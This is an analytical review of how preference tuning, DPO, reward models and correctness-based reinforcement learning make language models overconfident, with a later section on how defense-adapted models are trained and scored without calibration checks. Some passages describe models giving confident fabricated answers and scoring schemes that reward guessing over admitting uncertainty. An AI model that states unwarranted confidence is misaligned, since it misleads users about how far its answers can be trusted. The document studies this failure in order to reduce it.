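Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired their RLHF model with a single temperature of 2.5. The formula shows when this should work. Suppose the reward is proportional to the logarithm of the reference probability, $r = c \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so that people like an answer more if the model already found it likely. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + c/\beta}$$

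With $c = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 2.5, which turns probabilities of 60% and 40% into about 73% and 27%. For a one-token answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, raising probabilities to the power 2.5 is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.4. Dividing the output scores by 2.5 therefore restores the original probabilities for every question.

Real preferences may come close to this case. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2025 report by Zhang and colleagues that annotators favor responses that base models rate as more likely, even among equally correct ones. Kadavath and colleagues describe a similar pattern outside calibration, where an RLHF model scored much like a base model at a lower temperature on tests of gender bias.

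When the reward difference between answers varies from question to question, no single temperature can restore the reference model's probabilities. For example, the reference model might be split 60/40 on two questions. If the reward model scores the likelier answer 0.2 higher on the first question and scores both answers equally on the second, the tuned model gives the likelier answers 92% and 60%. Lowering the 92% to 60% takes a temperature of about 5.9, which also lowers the 60% to 52%. The problem is worse if the reward model scores the less likely answer 0.2 higher. Tuning then raises that answer from 40% to 83%, and no temperature can bring it below 50%, because temperature never changes which answer ranks first.

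On multiple-choice tests, much of the damage to calibration seems reversible. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, fitted one temperature per model on questions with known answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the tuned Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.108 to 0.015, and that of Qwen2.5-14B from 0.167 to 0.023. Calibration improved less in the four models that Xiao and colleagues tested in 2025, so the result depends on the model or the mix of questions. ECE averages over the answers in a bin, so a low value can hide individual questions on which the model's confidence is still too high or too low.

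### DPO and the growing margin

To derive DPO from the same objective, Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the optimum so that the tuned model's own probabilities express the reward, then insert this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The loss for one pair of answers is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

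where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The margin $\Delta$ measures how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

At the start of training, $\Delta$ is zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 2, to 0.02 at 4 and to 0.002 at 6, but never to zero. A wider margin always lowers the loss further, though by less and less, because DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

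The margin would stop growing if the dataset recorded disagreement among annotators. If 100 people judged the same pair and 55 chose the first answer, the average loss would be lowest at $\beta\Delta = 0.2$, and a wider margin would increase the loss. When the dataset records only one judgment per pair, a 55-to-45 preference looks the same as a unanimous one, and the loss has no such minimum. DPO can therefore overshoot even the RLHF optimum, which already gave 92% in the worked example.

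At $\beta = 0.1$, a $\beta\Delta$ of 2 means the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. In a pair of long responses, small changes to the probabilities of a few hundred tokens can together produce that factor, whereas in a pair of one-word answers, one or two tokens must account for all of it.

Huang and colleagues state the argument as a theorem about facts the model doesn't know. They argue that when the reference model gives both answers almost no probability, DPO drives the margin toward infinity and the model reduces its loss by scaling up its output scores. The slope they derive is correct, but it is the same for facts the model does know. The theorem also assumes that the model will widen the margin by sharpening its predictions in general. The model could instead learn which of those particular answers people preferred, and only experiments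 can settle which happens.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues attribute the calibration loss to preference collapse, the name the 2024 paper on RLHF gave to the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. In a collapsed model, the preferred answer's share of the pair's probability exceeds the share of people who prefer it:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

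They argue that the tendency carries over to pairs the model never saw in training, and from there to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one of the letters A to D whether or not it is correct. This would explain why tuning on chat responses worsens calibration on school science questions.

The step from chat responses to answer letters is the least certain part of the explanation. Xiao and colleagues show that calibration on multiple-choice questions gets worse after DPO, as the explanation predicts, but other side effects of the training could produce the same result. DPO could plausibly affect the letters by widening the gap between the highest and second-highest output scores in general, since the model computes letters and ordinary words with the same final layers.

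Research on random sampling offers some independent support. When asked to draw a random value from a distribution, instruction-tuned models tend to give the same answer every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this failure to instruction-focused post-training and finds it directly in the models' output scores. According to *Sample What You Say* (2026), Jang and colleagues found that the failure worsens at every stage of post-training, though the same models can describe the distribution correctly. Picking a random value has little to do with which chat response people like, so the tendency to concentrate on one answer appears to spread beyond the kind of text used in tuning.

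### Changes by training stage and layer

The checkpoints that Huang and colleagues tested show when the concentration happens. For each stage, they measured the entropy of the first answer token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and the margin between the output scores of the two most likely tokens.

| Model series | Checkpoint | First-token entropy | First-token margin |
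|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B to Zephyr | Base | 3.15 | 1.59 |
| | After SFT | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| | After DPO | 0.70 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B to Tülu 3 | Base | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| | After SFT | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| | After DPO | 2.15 | 1.78 |
| | After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 1.94 | 2.02 |

A margin of 1.26 means that the most likely token is about 3.5 times as probable as the second most likely, and a margin of 2.02 means that it is 7.5 times as probable. In the Mistral series, SFT cut entropy by 37% by removing unlikely alternatives, but left the margin about the same. DPO then more than doubled the margin. The pattern is less distinct in the Tülu series. Entropy fell most during SFT and the margin grew most during DPO, but every stage lowered entropy and widened the margin.

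Huang and colleagues suggest that SFT narrows the distribution because its log loss penalizes spread-out predictions. That can't be the whole explanation, since pretraining uses the same loss and leaves base models well calibrated. The data probably matters more. A base model has to allow for many ways of continuing a text, while an SFT model has learned that a short question gets a short answer in a certain style. This narrowing isn't overconfidence if the excluded tokens were only different openings and formats.

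The large DPO effect in the Mistral series also calls for caution. Huang and colleagues treat the first token as the model's choice of answer, but Zephyr's replies are so long that the first token is probably often a stock opening word. Zephyr's margin of 3.85 may therefore reflect its writing style more than its confidence in a fact. Tülu's smaller changes are better evidence because its answers are short.

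#### Where in the network confidence appears

These models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. Huang and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to see what the model would have predicted at each earlier layer. It applies the model's final output step to the state after that layer. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the margin stayed at 0.3 or less through layer 26, then passed 4.0 within three layers.

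Huang and colleagues conclude that overconfidence emerges late in the network, but they looked only at answers that ended with at least 95% confidence, and right and wrong answers followed nearly the same path. The late jump is therefore a feature of confident answers in general and doesn't show that tuning changed the late layers in particular. The lens may also understate how far earlier layers have settled on an answer, because the output step was trained to read only the last layer.

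The same analysis shows that these mistakes are rarely near misses. In the tuned model, the correct token ranked first in only 3.8% of the confident errors and below 50th in more than 35%. Lowering the model's confidence in such answers would help a user who rejects doubtful answers, but it wouldn't help the model produce the correct ones.

Luo and colleagues compared the tuned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer on the same MMLU questions. When both versions chose the same answer, their predictions stayed close across the layers, but the tuned version ended up more confident. Luo and colleagues call this confidence drift, and a uniformly lower temperature would produce it. When the versions chose different answers, their predictions were almost identical in the early layers and then split abruptly at an intermediate one. This pattern, which they call process drift, is consistent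 with a reward that favored a different answer.

#### Limiting the margin

To test whether growing margins cause confident errors, Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on them. Their version of DPO replaces $\beta\Delta$ in the loss with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and a limit:

$$M_{\max} = 3.8 \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{H_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

$H_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the entropy of the reference model's prediction and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The limit is 3.8 when the reference model is certain and falls toward 1.4 as the model becomes less certain. Once a pair reaches its limit, it no longer affects training.

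They trained Mistral-7B with each version, starting from a checkpoint that made 1,615 confident errors on their 22,267 factual questions.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, limited margin | ECE, standard DPO | ECE, limited margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
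| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

After eight passes, the version with the limit made 850 fewer confident errors than standard DPO, a reduction of 35.3%. Its accuracy stayed at 47.6%, while accuracy under standard DPO fell to 43.8%. The two versions differed only in the limit, so this is good evidence that unlimited margins can cause confident errors. Huang and colleagues' appendix gives a larger reduction after three passes than the main results do (21.9% against 14.7%), but the figures for one, eight and ten passes agree.

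The limit's practical benefit is smaller than the headline figure. Huang and colleagues describe the long run as a stress test. After one pass, standard DPO had added only 15 confident errors to the starting checkpoint and the limit prevented 39, so stopping early would avoid most of the harm. ECE still rose with the limit, which means other overconfident answers kept accumulating below the 95% threshold.

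The effect also varied between models. On a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, standard DPO raised confident errors from 102 to 132, while the limited version lowered them to 94. On Qwen3-8B, standard DPO didn't produce runaway margins, and the limit made almost no difference.

### Reward models that favor confident wording

The causes so far affect token confidence, but a reward model can also reward high stated confidence directly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) first asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. The SFT models used a wide range of scores. The two models trained from them, one with RLHF and one with DPO, mostly used the top of the scale.

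Leng and colleagues then looked for a cause in the reward models. They used RewardBench, a standard test of reward models that contains pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They added a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and checked which version the reward model scored higher. Given two copies of the same response, the reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even if it was a rejected response. When the rejected response had a high confidence score and the chosen one had a low one, the reward models scored the rejected response higher much more often than they had without confidence scores.

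Because the scores were random, this preference had nothing to do with the quality of the answer. But it doesn't prove that people prefer high confidence scores. Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, as Leng and colleagues note, so the reward models may have learned to favor assertive prose and generalized that preference to the scores.

#### Two changes to the reward

Leng and colleagues tested two corrections to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. PPO-M retrains the reward model on copies of each response with different confidence scores, so that it favors high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training. It removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer, and computes

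$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the score of the bare answer, $\bar{r}$ a running average of recent scores and $s$ the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence. An answer 1 point below average loses 0.8 at 90% confidence and gains 0.8 at 10%.

On six test sets, both methods gave Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B lower ECEs than ordinary PPO, with similar or better accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, PPO-M lowered Llama's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. A control model received the same prompts asking for confidence but kept the ordinary reward model. It was less well calibrated than the models trained with either method, so the improvement came from the changed reward and not from practice in stating confidence.

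Neither PPO-C nor PPO-M rewards the model for stating an exact probability. PPO-C's bonus is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so if an answer has a 60% chance of scoring 1 point above average and a 40% chance of scoring 1 point below, the model gets the largest expected bonus by stating 100%. PPO-M teaches only that some answers deserve high confidence and others low. In both methods, a "good" answer is one that a reward model or an annotator liked, whether or not it was true.

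### Tests that give no credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models also encourages overconfidence. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" is worth nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would be better only when the model was more than 50% confident.

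"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares a model that always signals its uncertainty with a similar one that guesses instead. If both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and guesses on the other 40 are right 10% of the time, the first model scores 60 and the second scores 64. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring version will therefore keep the one that guesses, even if no training step rewarded guessing directly.

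This mechanism affects whether a model answers at all, and a model can answer even when its token confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one co-author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation suggests that the model had spread its probability over many dates, but a user who saw only one reply would see a definite date and no sign of that uncertainty.

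The incentive follows from simple arithmetic, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much it contributes to overconfidence in current models. They also cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some kinds of false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Post-training can therefore make a model's answers correct more often while still discouraging answers such as "I don't know."

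### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Replacing people's preferences with a program that checks answers removes the taste for confident prose, but it doesn't restore calibration. Suppose that, given everything the model has learned, answer A has a 60% chance of being correct and answer B 40%. If the model gives A with probability $q$ and earns one point for a correct answer, its expected reward is

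$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

The expected reward is highest at $q = 1$, whereas log loss would have been lowest at $q = 0.6$. On questions the model can't fully resolve, a correctness reward therefore trains it to give its best guess every time, and its token confidence approaches 100% while its accuracy stays at 60%.

In the Tülu series, the reinforcement learning stage after DPO lowered the entropy and widened the margin again. *Sample What You Say* reports that studies from 2025 also found falling entropy during reinforcement learning for reasoning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites other reports from that year that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, tend to be less calibrated and hallucinate more than base models.

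#### Adding a Brier term

Damani and colleagues tested whether a different reward would avoid the problem. They asked the model to state a confidence $q$ with each answer and used the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.20 when the model states 100%, 0.27 at 90% and 0.36 at 60%, so honesty pays best. At the honest value, the expected reward is the square of the answer's chance of being right, and the model therefore also has a reason to pick the likeliest answer.

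Log loss would not work in place of the Brier score here, even though it also favors honest probabilities. An answer with a 60% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 60% would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. The model could do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn exactly 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty is bounded.

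They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from many of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the model's stated confidence on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
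|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness reward seems to have improved calibration on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose. The trained model's expected calibration errors equal its error rates of 37% and 46%, so its stated confidence must have been near 100% on almost every answer. That confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). The base model's AUROC was only 0.54, so the reward removed a signal that was already very weak.

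The probabilities of the model's answer tokens still carried information about which answers were right. On HotpotQA, they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the stated confidence of the model trained with the Brier term (0.69). But they were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the answer tokens are nearly certain by the time it writes them.

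On HotpotQA, the Brier term reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point and nearly eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE). On the other datasets, the ECE was 0.21, about half the base model's but still large. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the term lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

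### Which causes rest on experiments

Leng and colleagues come closest to isolating a cause by changing only one part of the training. Their control model shows that an ordinary reward model makes stated confidence worse than a corrected one does. Damani and colleagues also kept the base model and the questions the same, but only the model with the Brier term was trained to analyze its uncertainty and state a number, which may explain some of its advantage. Their results still show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce overconfidence, since a different reward avoided most of it on the questions used in training.

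Huang and colleagues also tested this directly by limiting the DPO margin, but they found a large effect only after many passes through the data. Most of the confident errors in their Mistral model were there before the experiment began, so this effect can't explain them.

The evidence for the other explanations is weaker. The RLHF formula is a mathematical result, but no experiment described here varied $\beta$ and measured calibration. Preference collapse is consistent with the decline in multiple-choice calibration but has not been isolated as its cause. The stage-by-stage figures are correlational because each stage changes both the data and the objective, and separating their effects requires training with different objectives on identical data. The layer analyses show where confidence appears in the network, but not why. Kalai and colleagues support the abstention-scoring explanation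 with an argument about incentives.

All of the interventions used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The mathematics of the objectives doesn't depend on model size, but the relative importance of these causes might. Developers of commercial models also rarely disclose the values of $\beta$, the number of passes or the reward models they use.

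## How models are adapted for defense use and what was tested

Developers of defense language models have mostly used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on questions and answers that another language model wrote from military documents. In the three best-documented cases, the developers measured how often the resulting model was right, but not whether its confidence matched its accuracy.

The oldest case is TRACLM, a series of models from the US Army's Research and Analysis Center. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes three versions of it. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) presents a commercial model small enough to run on a laptop without a network connection. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) reports on Salute-LLM, which two South Korean universities built with the defense company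 Hanwha Systems.

| Model | Starting model | Defense training data | Training stages | Defense tests | Calibration reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v3 | Mistral-7B (base) | About 500,000 question-answer pairs | SFT | Multiple choice | No |
| EdgeRunner 20B | gpt-oss-20b (tuned) | 1.6 million question-answer pairs | SFT | Free text | No |
| Salute-LLM | Qwen3-8B-Base | 107 million tokens of text, 255,000 question-answer pairs, 19,000 preference pairs | Continued pretraining, SFT, DPO | Multiple choice and free text | No |

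### Starting models

Defense organizations receive only tuned models when they use hosted products, such as the models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Anthropic's Claude Gov. In an ordinary chat window, users of these products can check only the model's stated confidence.

In 2025, OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models for anyone to download, but only in tuned form, without the base versions. EdgeRunner 20B, which was built from gpt-oss-20b, therefore started from a model that already had a chat format and three settings for how long to reason before answering. Any calibration error in gpt-oss-20b predates the military training and, as with closed models, outsiders can't tell how much of it came from OpenAI's tuning.

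Other developers, including Mistral, Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama), publish base weights. Ruiz and Sell built all three versions of TRACLM from base models, first a 3-billion-parameter model called RedPajama, then Llama-2-7B, then Mistral-7B. Park and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base. So in two of the three documented cases, the defense developer had the base model and chose the later training itself, and anyone with the final weights can compare them with the base model.

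In 2022, the Army's Research and Analysis Center used T0, a small open model, to summarize documents from a large Army experiment. The work took place on classified networks, which ruled out a commercial service, and T0 handled Army jargon and descriptions of equipment poorly. A model that the Army could host and retrain itself seemed likely to solve both problems.

Much less public information is available about two commercial defense models, and it comes from their vendors. Scale AI announced Defense Llama in 2024 and described it as a version of Meta's Llama 3 fine-tuned for national security work. Meta publishes Llama 3 in both base and instruction-tuned versions, so readers can't tell from the name which one Scale started from. IBM announced its Defense Model in 2025. It is built on IBM's Granite models, which also come in both versions, and draws on data from Janes, a publisher of defense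 intelligence. A buyer of either product would have to ask the vendor which weights it used and what training it added.

### How developers write the training data

Ruiz and Sell downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified documents, about 82 million tokens, from the U.S. Army's publishing website. Regulations made up the largest share (20%), followed by technical publications and equipment manuals. Field manuals, which many people would think of as doctrine, made up 7%.

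Ruiz and Sell made the first version of TRACLM by continued pretraining on this Army text. It could continue a passage of Army prose but couldn't follow instructions reliably. For the second version, they added supervised fine-tuning on 52,000 general question-answer pairs. This version answered single questions well but had trouble with follow-up questions, which they attributed to the fine-tuning dataset being small and having no military examples.

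For the third version, Ruiz and Sell turned the manuals themselves into question-and-answer pairs. They split the text into passages and had Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a larger tuned model, write a pair for each of several categories, such as summarizing a passage or using its vocabulary correctly. The same model then graded each pair. If a pair failed, the model tried again, up to ten times, and they dropped any passage that still failed. This produced about 500,000 military pairs, which they shuffled together with about 300,000 general ones.

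The two later projects follow the same basic plan with more checks. For EdgeRunner 20B, one language model summarizes each document, a second uses the summary as context to write question-answer pairs from the document's passages, and a third accepts, repairs or rejects each pair. For SALUTE, a planning model first assigns each passage to one of eight tasks or discards it. Another step writes the questions, and the model that answers them receives the original passage and three related ones. News supplied 64% of SALUTE's question-answer pairs, though Park and colleagues describe it as a model of doctrine and news.

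In all three projects, one model writes answers using a source passage, and a second model is then trained to produce those answers from the questions alone. Ruiz and Sell instructed the first model not to mention the source text and to favor longer answers full of military terms. Park and colleagues asked for concise but complete answers. The training data therefore pairs each military question with a definite, well-informed answer, even when the question concerns a detail the second model has never learned. This could train a model to answer confidently whether or not it has learned the relevant facts, but none of the three projects tested for this.

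The filtering may add to the problem. FitzGerald and colleagues removed "uninformative responses" from the data but don't define the phrase. It could mean blank or garbled output, or it could also cover answers such as "the document does not specify". In the second case, the filter removed the examples most likely to teach the model to answer "I don't know". Anyone buying the model could find out by asking for the filter's instructions and a sample of what it removed.

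In one of SALUTE's eight tasks, the model must identify the factors, indicators and uncertainties an analyst should examine to judge a military development. In a published example, the question is what an environmental assessment must cover before the US Air Force decides where to put a headquarters. The model has to list the right considerations but never has to say how likely an outcome is, so the task gives no direct practice in assigning probabilities.

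All this material is public. In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train models on classified data. Training on classified data would bring the text closer to analysts' real questions but also make the results harder for outsiders to check. The companies would have their own base models and could measure calibration before and after each training stage if the contract required it.

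### Where preference tuning comes in

Ruiz and Sell used only SFT for TRACLM-v3. They trained Mistral-7B on the combined data for three passes, which took 26 hours on four GPUs, and left DPO for future work. FitzGerald and colleagues also added only SFT, but on top of whatever training OpenAI had already given gpt-oss.

Salute-LLM is the only one of the three for which one defense developer controlled continued pretraining, SFT and preference tuning. Park and colleagues began with 107 million tokens of doctrine and government documents, after removing duplicates and the 15% of passages that a quality model rated lowest. They mixed in about 10 million tokens of ordinary web text to preserve the model's general abilities.

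Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had two rounds. The first combined the 255,000 military pairs with 939,000 general ones from the open Tülu 3 project, so about a fifth of the examples were military. The second kept the same military pairs but cut the general ones to 100,000, which raised the military share to 72%.

Defense data made up a much smaller share of the DPO stage. It used 19,000 defense preference pairs and 273,000 general pairs from Tülu 3, so about 6.5% of the data was defense-related. If DPO damaged Salute-LLM's calibration, as it has in other models, it did so with data mostly unrelated to defense. A buyer who hears that a model went through "defense preference tuning" should ask what share of the preference data was about defense.

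Park and colleagues made each defense pair by taking a good answer from the SFT data and having Qwen3-30B write a worse one. The worse answer had to be fluent and plausible but incomplete, too general, confused, or weakly grounded in the source. They defined a weakly grounded answer in their instructions as one that adds "unsupported or overconfident claims". Some of the pairs therefore steer the model away from claiming too much, which general preference data may not do.

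This is unlikely to amount to calibration training, though. The preferred answer in each pair is complete and never states a probability. Park and colleagues also filtered out the worse answers that contained refusal-style phrases, so these pairs can't teach the model when "I don't know" would be better or worse than an attempt. They used the standard DPO loss (β = 0.1), which doesn't limit the margin between the preferred and worse answers, although they made only one pass through the data.

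Park and colleagues estimate that the whole process took about 166 hours of processor time on Nvidia B200s, of which continued pretraining took four. This is little enough compute that many defense organizations could repeat the process, including with changes to a single stage.

#### How easily fine-tuning does damage

FitzGerald and colleagues ran more than 40 full fine-tuning experiments. The results depended heavily on settings that a buyer rarely sees, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Three runs each made a single pass over the same data with the same batch size, and differed only in learning rate. The errors below are relative to the final EdgeRunner 20B model.

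| Learning rate | Extra errors, combat arms test | Extra errors, general military test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 35% | 13% |
| 0.000005 | 163% | 56% |
| 0.00001 | 515% | 128% |

Training at one learning rate produced a model slightly worse than the final version, and training at ten times that rate produced one that made six times as many errors as the final version on the combat arms test. All three runs also used artificial reasoning steps as training data, which FitzGerald and colleagues found harmful on their own, so the exact figures may not apply to other data.

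EdgeRunner 20B's developers also found that training in one chat format and then using the model in another worked slightly better than keeping the same format throughout. They attribute this to the unfamiliar format disturbing the model's original reasoning less. If so, much of EdgeRunner 20B's usefulness comes from behavior inherited from gpt-oss, and its calibration may be largely inherited too. The calibration point is a guess, because they compared only accuracy between runs.

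### What the accuracy results show

Park and colleagues tested the model after every stage. They wrote 973 four-option multiple-choice questions from passages they had kept out of training. They also set 2,638 free-text questions, had another language model grade the answers, and converted the grades to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Checkpoint | Multiple choice, defense | Free-text score, defense | MMLU (general knowledge) |
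|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.0% | 56.0 | 76.9% |
| After continued pretraining | 78.5% | 60.7 | 77.0% |
| After SFT | 85.1% | 63.5 | 74.7% |
| After DPO | 86.0% | 64.5 | 75.4% |

Continued pretraining and SFT each added more than 60 correct answers on the multiple-choice test. DPO added nine, which could easily be chance. When Park and colleagues skipped continued pretraining, DPO helped more, raising accuracy from 80.3% to 84.6%.

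Without military training, the official tuned version of Qwen3-8B scored 77.3% on the same questions. Letting it look up relevant passages before answering raised its score to 80.9%, but each question took ten times as long. Salute-LLM still scored higher, so the extra training seems to have taught the model something that searching the same material did not provide.

Qwen3-30B generated both the training pairs and the test questions, so some of the gain may come from training on a quarter of a million answers written in the same style as the test. Style can't be the main explanation, however, because Qwen3-30B itself scored only 78.1%.

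Park and colleagues also say that Salute-LLM keeps its general abilities, and compare its average of 64.7 on general benchmarks with the base model's 64.0. But Salute-LLM's average includes an instruction-following test that was not given to the base model. On the five tests given to both, Salute-LLM averages 63.4, slightly below the base model. This small loss still supports their conclusion.

Errors in the answer key affect measured calibration more than they affect model rankings. Five defense practitioners checked 400 of the questions and passed all of them. But a question could fail one criterion and still pass, and pass rates for individual criteria ranged from 87% to 97%. If a few percent of the official answers are wrong, a model that rightly assigns 99% probability to its answer will look overconfident on those questions. Errors at that rate would hardly change a comparison between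 72% and 86% accuracy, but they could account for much of an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03.

#### TRACLM and newer general models

Ruiz and Sell built a set of tests called MilBench. The test that is easiest to interpret has 577 questions from courses at the US Military Academy and the Army's staff college. TRACLM-v3 answered 69.9% correctly, compared with 57.7% for TRACLM's second version and 60.8% for Mistral's own tuned version of the same base model.

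Two general models with no Army training did at least as well as TRACLM on the 577-question test. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which had generated TRACLM's training data, scored 70.3%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 72.9%. Differences of that size are within the margin of error for a test of this length. TRACLM-v3 had a clearer lead in the average over all seven tests, which included three other Army tasks where it beat Mixtral, but a later release of Mistral's tuned model averaged 68.4 against TRACLM-v3's 69.2.

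The MilBench leaderboard also lists base models, and their scores are very low. Mistral-7B, the starting point for TRACLM-v3, answered only four of the 577 Army exam questions correctly (0.7%), far fewer than random guessing would. The low score probably reflects the scoring method rather than the model's knowledge. MilBench checks the model's five most likely next tokens and marks the question wrong if none of them is a valid answer. A base model that hasn't been trained to reply with a single letter will often fail that check.

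As a result, Ruiz and Sell's MilBench results can't show how fine-tuning changed a base model's knowledge or calibration. Base models can be tested, though, since Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72% on Park and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions.

#### EdgeRunner 20B and the missing error rates

FitzGerald and colleagues claim that EdgeRunner 20B matches or exceeds GPT-5 on most of their military tests. They report errors relative to those of GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, but don't publish either model's score. The table compares the two models at that setting.

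| Test | Questions | EdgeRunner errors relative to GPT-5 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | 27% fewer | 0.10 |
| Combat medic | 446 | 32% more | 0.08 |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | 0.42 |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | 0.003 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. FitzGerald and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as a tie, so they treat EdgeRunner 20B as matching GPT-5 on the first three tests. On tests this small, a tie often means only that there were too few questions to detect a difference. EdgeRunner 20B made a third more mistakes than GPT-5 on battlefield medicine, so it may not be as good there, and at the high reasoning setting it did significantly worse on that test. The result on general military knowledge is more reliable because it is based on 5,000 questions.

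The same caution applies to the claim that military training did not harm performance on other tasks. EdgeRunner 20B was significantly worse than gpt-oss-20b in only one of 18 comparisons on general benchmarks, about what chance would produce. This rules out a large loss of accuracy but not a modest one, and it does not show whether the model's confidence changed.

Relative error rates are particularly unhelpful for judging calibration. If GPT-5 gets 5% of the medical questions wrong, "32% more" means an error rate of 6.6%, but if GPT-5 gets 40% wrong, the same phrase means 52.8%. A model that was always certain would have an ECE of 0.07 in the first case and 0.53 in the second. Without the underlying scores, a buyer can't tell whether unchecked confidence would be a minor problem or a serious danger.

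### What the tests reward

None of the three projects reports an ECE, a Brier score, a reliability diagram or any other comparison of confidence with accuracy, in the main text or the appendices. Their scoring rules also don't take confidence into account. MilBench counts correct answer letters, and the free-text graders compare each answer with a reference and assign marks for correctness or completeness.

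Such grading can penalize a model for admitting that it doesn't know. In one example from Park and colleagues, the question was why Secretary Hegseth thinks that demanding a "blemish-free record" harms the military. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined to answer, and Qwen3-8B questioned whether Hegseth had said it, naming Lloyd Austin as defense secretary. Both scored poorly, while Salute-LLM, which had trained on recent defense news, gave a full answer and got top marks.

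Salute-LLM's answer was clearly the most useful, but Llama's response was reasonable for a model that may have had no information about the event. A confident made-up answer could have scored higher than Llama's. Kalai and colleagues describe this incentive in general benchmarks, and it will also affect a defense developer who picks the checkpoint with the best score.

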